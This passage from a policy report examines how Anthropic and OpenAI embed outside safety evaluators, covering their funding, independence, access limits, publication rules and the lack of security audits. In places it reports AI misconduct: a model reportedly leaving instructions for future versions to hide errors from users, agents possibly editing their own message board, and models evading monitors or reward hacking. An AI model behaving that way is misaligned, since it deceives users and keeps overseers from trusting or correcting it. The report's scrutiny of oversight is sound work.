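Accenture's financial independence from Anthropic is more doubtful than METR's. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that METR would use its own money but Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, although Anthropic wants shared or government funding in the long term. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter asking that embedded evaluators have no "other significant commercial business" with the developers they evaluate. Accenture had announced in December 2025 that it would train about 30,000 staff to use Claude and help its clients adopt it, so an unfavourable report on Claude could hurt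 Accenture's own sales.

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR responds that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. Friendships and former jobs in the industry are harder to rule out than funding, since the field is small and most qualified people will have both.

### OpenAI's four assessors

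OpenAI embedded more organisations in the company but gave each a narrower task. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and the laboratory Transluce.

| Assessor | Task | Announced scope |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Judge whether models covertly work against their developers and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months |
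| Goodfire | Study models' internal computations to monitor and correct training | Researchers embedded at OpenAI, using Goodfire's own software |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far; a later assessment of its monitors |
| Transluce | Review OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | Six weeks on site |

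Apollo's task is the closest to a complete loss-of-control audit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that Apollo will assess: that training did not encourage models to subvert oversight, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal any attempt. Apollo can use training data, test results, records of flagged behaviour and versions of a model saved at different points in training. If subversion first appears halfway through training, for example, Apollo could compare the versions from before and after it appeared and examine what the company rewarded in between.

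OpenAI has reason to want these claims checked. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol had begun during training to leave instructions for future versions of itself to hide errors from users. Apollo knows OpenAI's methods from earlier joint research, which is listed in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). In one project, Apollo stress-tested training that OpenAI had designed to prevent models from scheming. That experience will save time, but others should judge any techniques that Apollo helped to develop.

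Transluce will examine OpenAI's tests rather than its models. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce staff will review how well OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and "reward hacking", in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. A test with only obvious opportunities to cheat might miss a model that cheats only when detection seems unlikely.

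Goodfire's role is harder to call an audit. OpenAI's researchers will be the main readers of its findings and will use them to improve their models, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire declined. If Goodfire helps to correct a training run, someone else should judge the result.

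OpenAI has given the four organisations separate tasks, but their conclusions depend on one another. Apollo's claim about strong tests would be less convincing if Transluce found that the tests miss deception. METR might find that a reward in the largest training run taught a model to avoid its monitors, which would be directly relevant to Apollo's claim about training. The assessors therefore need a right to share findings, just as separate auditors of theft and loss of control would. Their schedules also matter, because Transluce's six weeks could end long before Apollo writes its reports.

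One of Apollo's claims also depends on security. To conclude that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, Apollo needs records that models haven't altered. After the Hugging Face incident, the outside investigators couldn't rule out that agents had edited their own message board. A security auditor could test the recording system, but none of the four assessors' announced tasks is to audit it. METR's planned assessment of the monitors comes closest.

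### Limits on access and publication

OpenAI decides which of its staff Apollo may question, though Apollo can suggest names. UA.News reports that Apollo's access is also limited to agreed claims, models and periods, and that OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or reveal intellectual property. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable.

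Apollo can publish its own conclusions in two reports, one on training and one on tests, internal use and detection. OpenAI may remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion. Apollo can explain how the removals affect what readers can check, a right it calls "meta-transparency".

A stricter rule applies to conversations with employees. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo may not publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds independent proof, such as a gap in the monitor's records. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may report that OpenAI declined and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and mistakes but also gives the company some control over how quickly an embarrassing fact becomes public.

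Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises these conditions and the different terms OpenAI gave each assessor. Transluce, for example, can use only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's work would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October. Ideally, METR wanted evaluators to have the same access to code and computing systems as an employee studying similar questions. The magazine isn't a neutral observer, because its publisher has sued OpenAI, but OpenAI wrote the footnote itself.

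METR's team can follow a concern through most of Anthropic's internal systems, while at OpenAI it can set its own priorities, but at first only within one training run. A team that spends months on a single run may understand it far better than one that tries to follow everything. But its findings can't support a conclusion about the whole company, and a problem in a smaller run would be outside its scope.

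### Altman's promise

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports that many safety researchers think the November programme falls well short of this. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

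Von Arx considers interviews important because employees can point out what an evaluator has missed. The investigation of the Hugging Face incident supports her view. The investigators substantially revised their findings after they received evidence beyond what OpenAI first selected.

OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list and have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said the programme gives "deep access" to some of OpenAI's most sensitive tools and models.

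No standards exist, but Anthropic had the same problem a month earlier and still gave METR much wider access. OpenAI's better argument is the danger of leaks. Its employees discuss almost everything on an internal messaging system, from which a hacker reportedly took information in 2023. Letting four more organisations read such messages would give spies more people to target. OpenAI could reduce that risk by having assessors search the messages on site, on company computers that record every search. This would still expose some secrets, but OpenAI would know who had searched for what.

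Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors and thinks the programme may well satisfy the White House Accord, which calls for much less than Altman did. He concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's own promise and hopes OpenAI will treat the pilot as a step towards meeting it.

### The dismissals

In October, OpenAI had dismissed three employees who worked on safety, which had already raised doubts about the promise. The three said they feared the company was retreating from embedded evaluation. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. When OpenAI announced its programme, he wrote that embedded auditing works only if auditors have employee-level access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". He called Altman's September message an "awkward overpromise" and said the company wanted to withdraw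 it quietly.

In its public answer about the programme, OpenAI describes the November terms as a beginning, while Korbak describes them as a retreat. Both descriptions fit a pilot with narrow access, and OpenAI's terms for the next phase will show which is more accurate. The fears of the three former employees don't establish why OpenAI dismissed them. But whatever the reason for a dismissal, an assessor is worse off when the company dismisses the person who knew where the evidence was. An agreement could require the developer to name a replacement promptly and let the assessor interview the departing employee.

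### Who checks the defences against theft

OpenAI says its initial assessments focus on "alignment and safeguards". Anthropic has described METR's work as risk assessment, SecureBio's as a review of chemical and biological risks, and Faculty's as tests of models and their safeguards. None of these is a security audit. Because METR may publish findings about incidents and practices, it could probably report a security failure it came across at Anthropic, but looking for such failures is not its job.

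Security checks come mainly from other firms. Anthropic and OpenAI both have SOC 2 reports and ISO/IEC 27001 certificates. OpenAI's SOC 2 report covers the business versions of ChatGPT and the service through which other companies use its models. Anthropic also has a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI. Schellman, the audit firm that Desai heads, issued that certificate in January 2025. Schellman also audits information security, but certificates from one firm under both standards would not amount to a joint audit of theft risk and loss-of-control risk.

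These certificates are better evidence about customers' data than about model weights. Suppose a SOC 2 auditor picks 25 people who left the company and confirms that each lost access to customers' conversations within a day. This suggests the company manages its accounts carefully, and the same login system may protect the weights. But the auditor hasn't learned how many current employees can copy an unreleased model, or whether a criminal group with several months to try could copy it. SOC 2's criteria don't specify which attackers the defences must stop, so readers can't use a favourable report to place a developer on RAND's scale.

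The audit may also cover the copy of the weights used to serve customers but leave out a copy in a research cluster. A reader can check the written scope of an ISO certificate and ask for the "statement of applicability", in which the company lists the security controls it has adopted and explains why it left others out. SOC 2 reports describe the audited system, but companies normally show the full report only to customers and others who sign a confidentiality agreement, so the public usually learns little more than that a report exists.

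OpenAI and Anthropic have both described plans for outside experts to test their security by attacking their systems. In March 2025 OpenAI announced that SpecterOps would carry out simulated attacks on its corporate, cloud and production systems. The announcement gave no results. Anthropic wrote in a 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous models, that it expected audits of its stronger security measures to include independent attacks by leading experts and checks on a sample of controls. The findings were to go to management.

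There are good reasons to keep security audit findings confidential, but the public has much less information about security than about loss of control. METR's published reviews show where it disagreed with Anthropic, whereas *Closing the AI Security Gap* had to rely partly on Anthropic's own report for security. A security auditor could safely publish more than a certificate, such as the scope of its tests and whether the developer fixed the serious problems it found.

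### The view from inside the company

In a 2025 report, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, treated third-party assessments as a complement to a developer's own work, useful for instance when the developer lacks expertise. A company that thinks this way will tend to hire an outsider for each question it can't answer alone, much as OpenAI has done. But the company must first recognise the question, and OpenAI's incident response leaders couldn't ask anyone to study a message board they didn't know about.

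An internal audit department could look for such gaps. Internal auditors are employees, but they report to the board of directors rather than to the managers whose work they check. Jonas Schuett argued in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023) that internal auditors could identify ineffective risk management, give the board a more accurate view of the risks and act as a contact for whistleblowers. He also wrote that internal and outside auditors need to coordinate their work.

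Schuett's argument suggests a way to connect the two audits, although it wasn't about whether to separate them. Internal auditors can see network records and model transcripts without taking secrets outside the company. They could keep the list of shared controls that separate auditors would need, and tell the board about any that nobody tests. At OpenAI, for example, the board could then ask a security firm to test the activity records before Apollo finishes its work.

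Internal auditors can't replace outsiders, because the company pays their salaries and its managers may influence their careers. They would also need the same scarce skills as other auditors. An internal auditor who knows only finance could confirm that a monitoring review took place on the right date, but not whether the reviewer asked the right questions. But tracking who tests what takes much less expertise than doing the tests, so even a small internal audit department could help.

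### The closest arrangement

Current practice most resembles separate auditors with separate overseers, except that the overseer for loss-of-control audits is largely missing. Accountancy boards and accreditation bodies supervise the firms that issue SOC 2 reports and ISO certificates. No comparable body yet supervises the work that METR, Apollo, Goodfire or Transluce do at developers, although California has begun to set standards for verifiers. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has announced a lead auditor who signs for both risks.

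For now, the developer connects the two kinds of audit. It chooses the auditors, sets most of their terms and may be the only party that receives all their results. A security finding that undermined Apollo's evidence would probably reach Apollo only if OpenAI passed it on.
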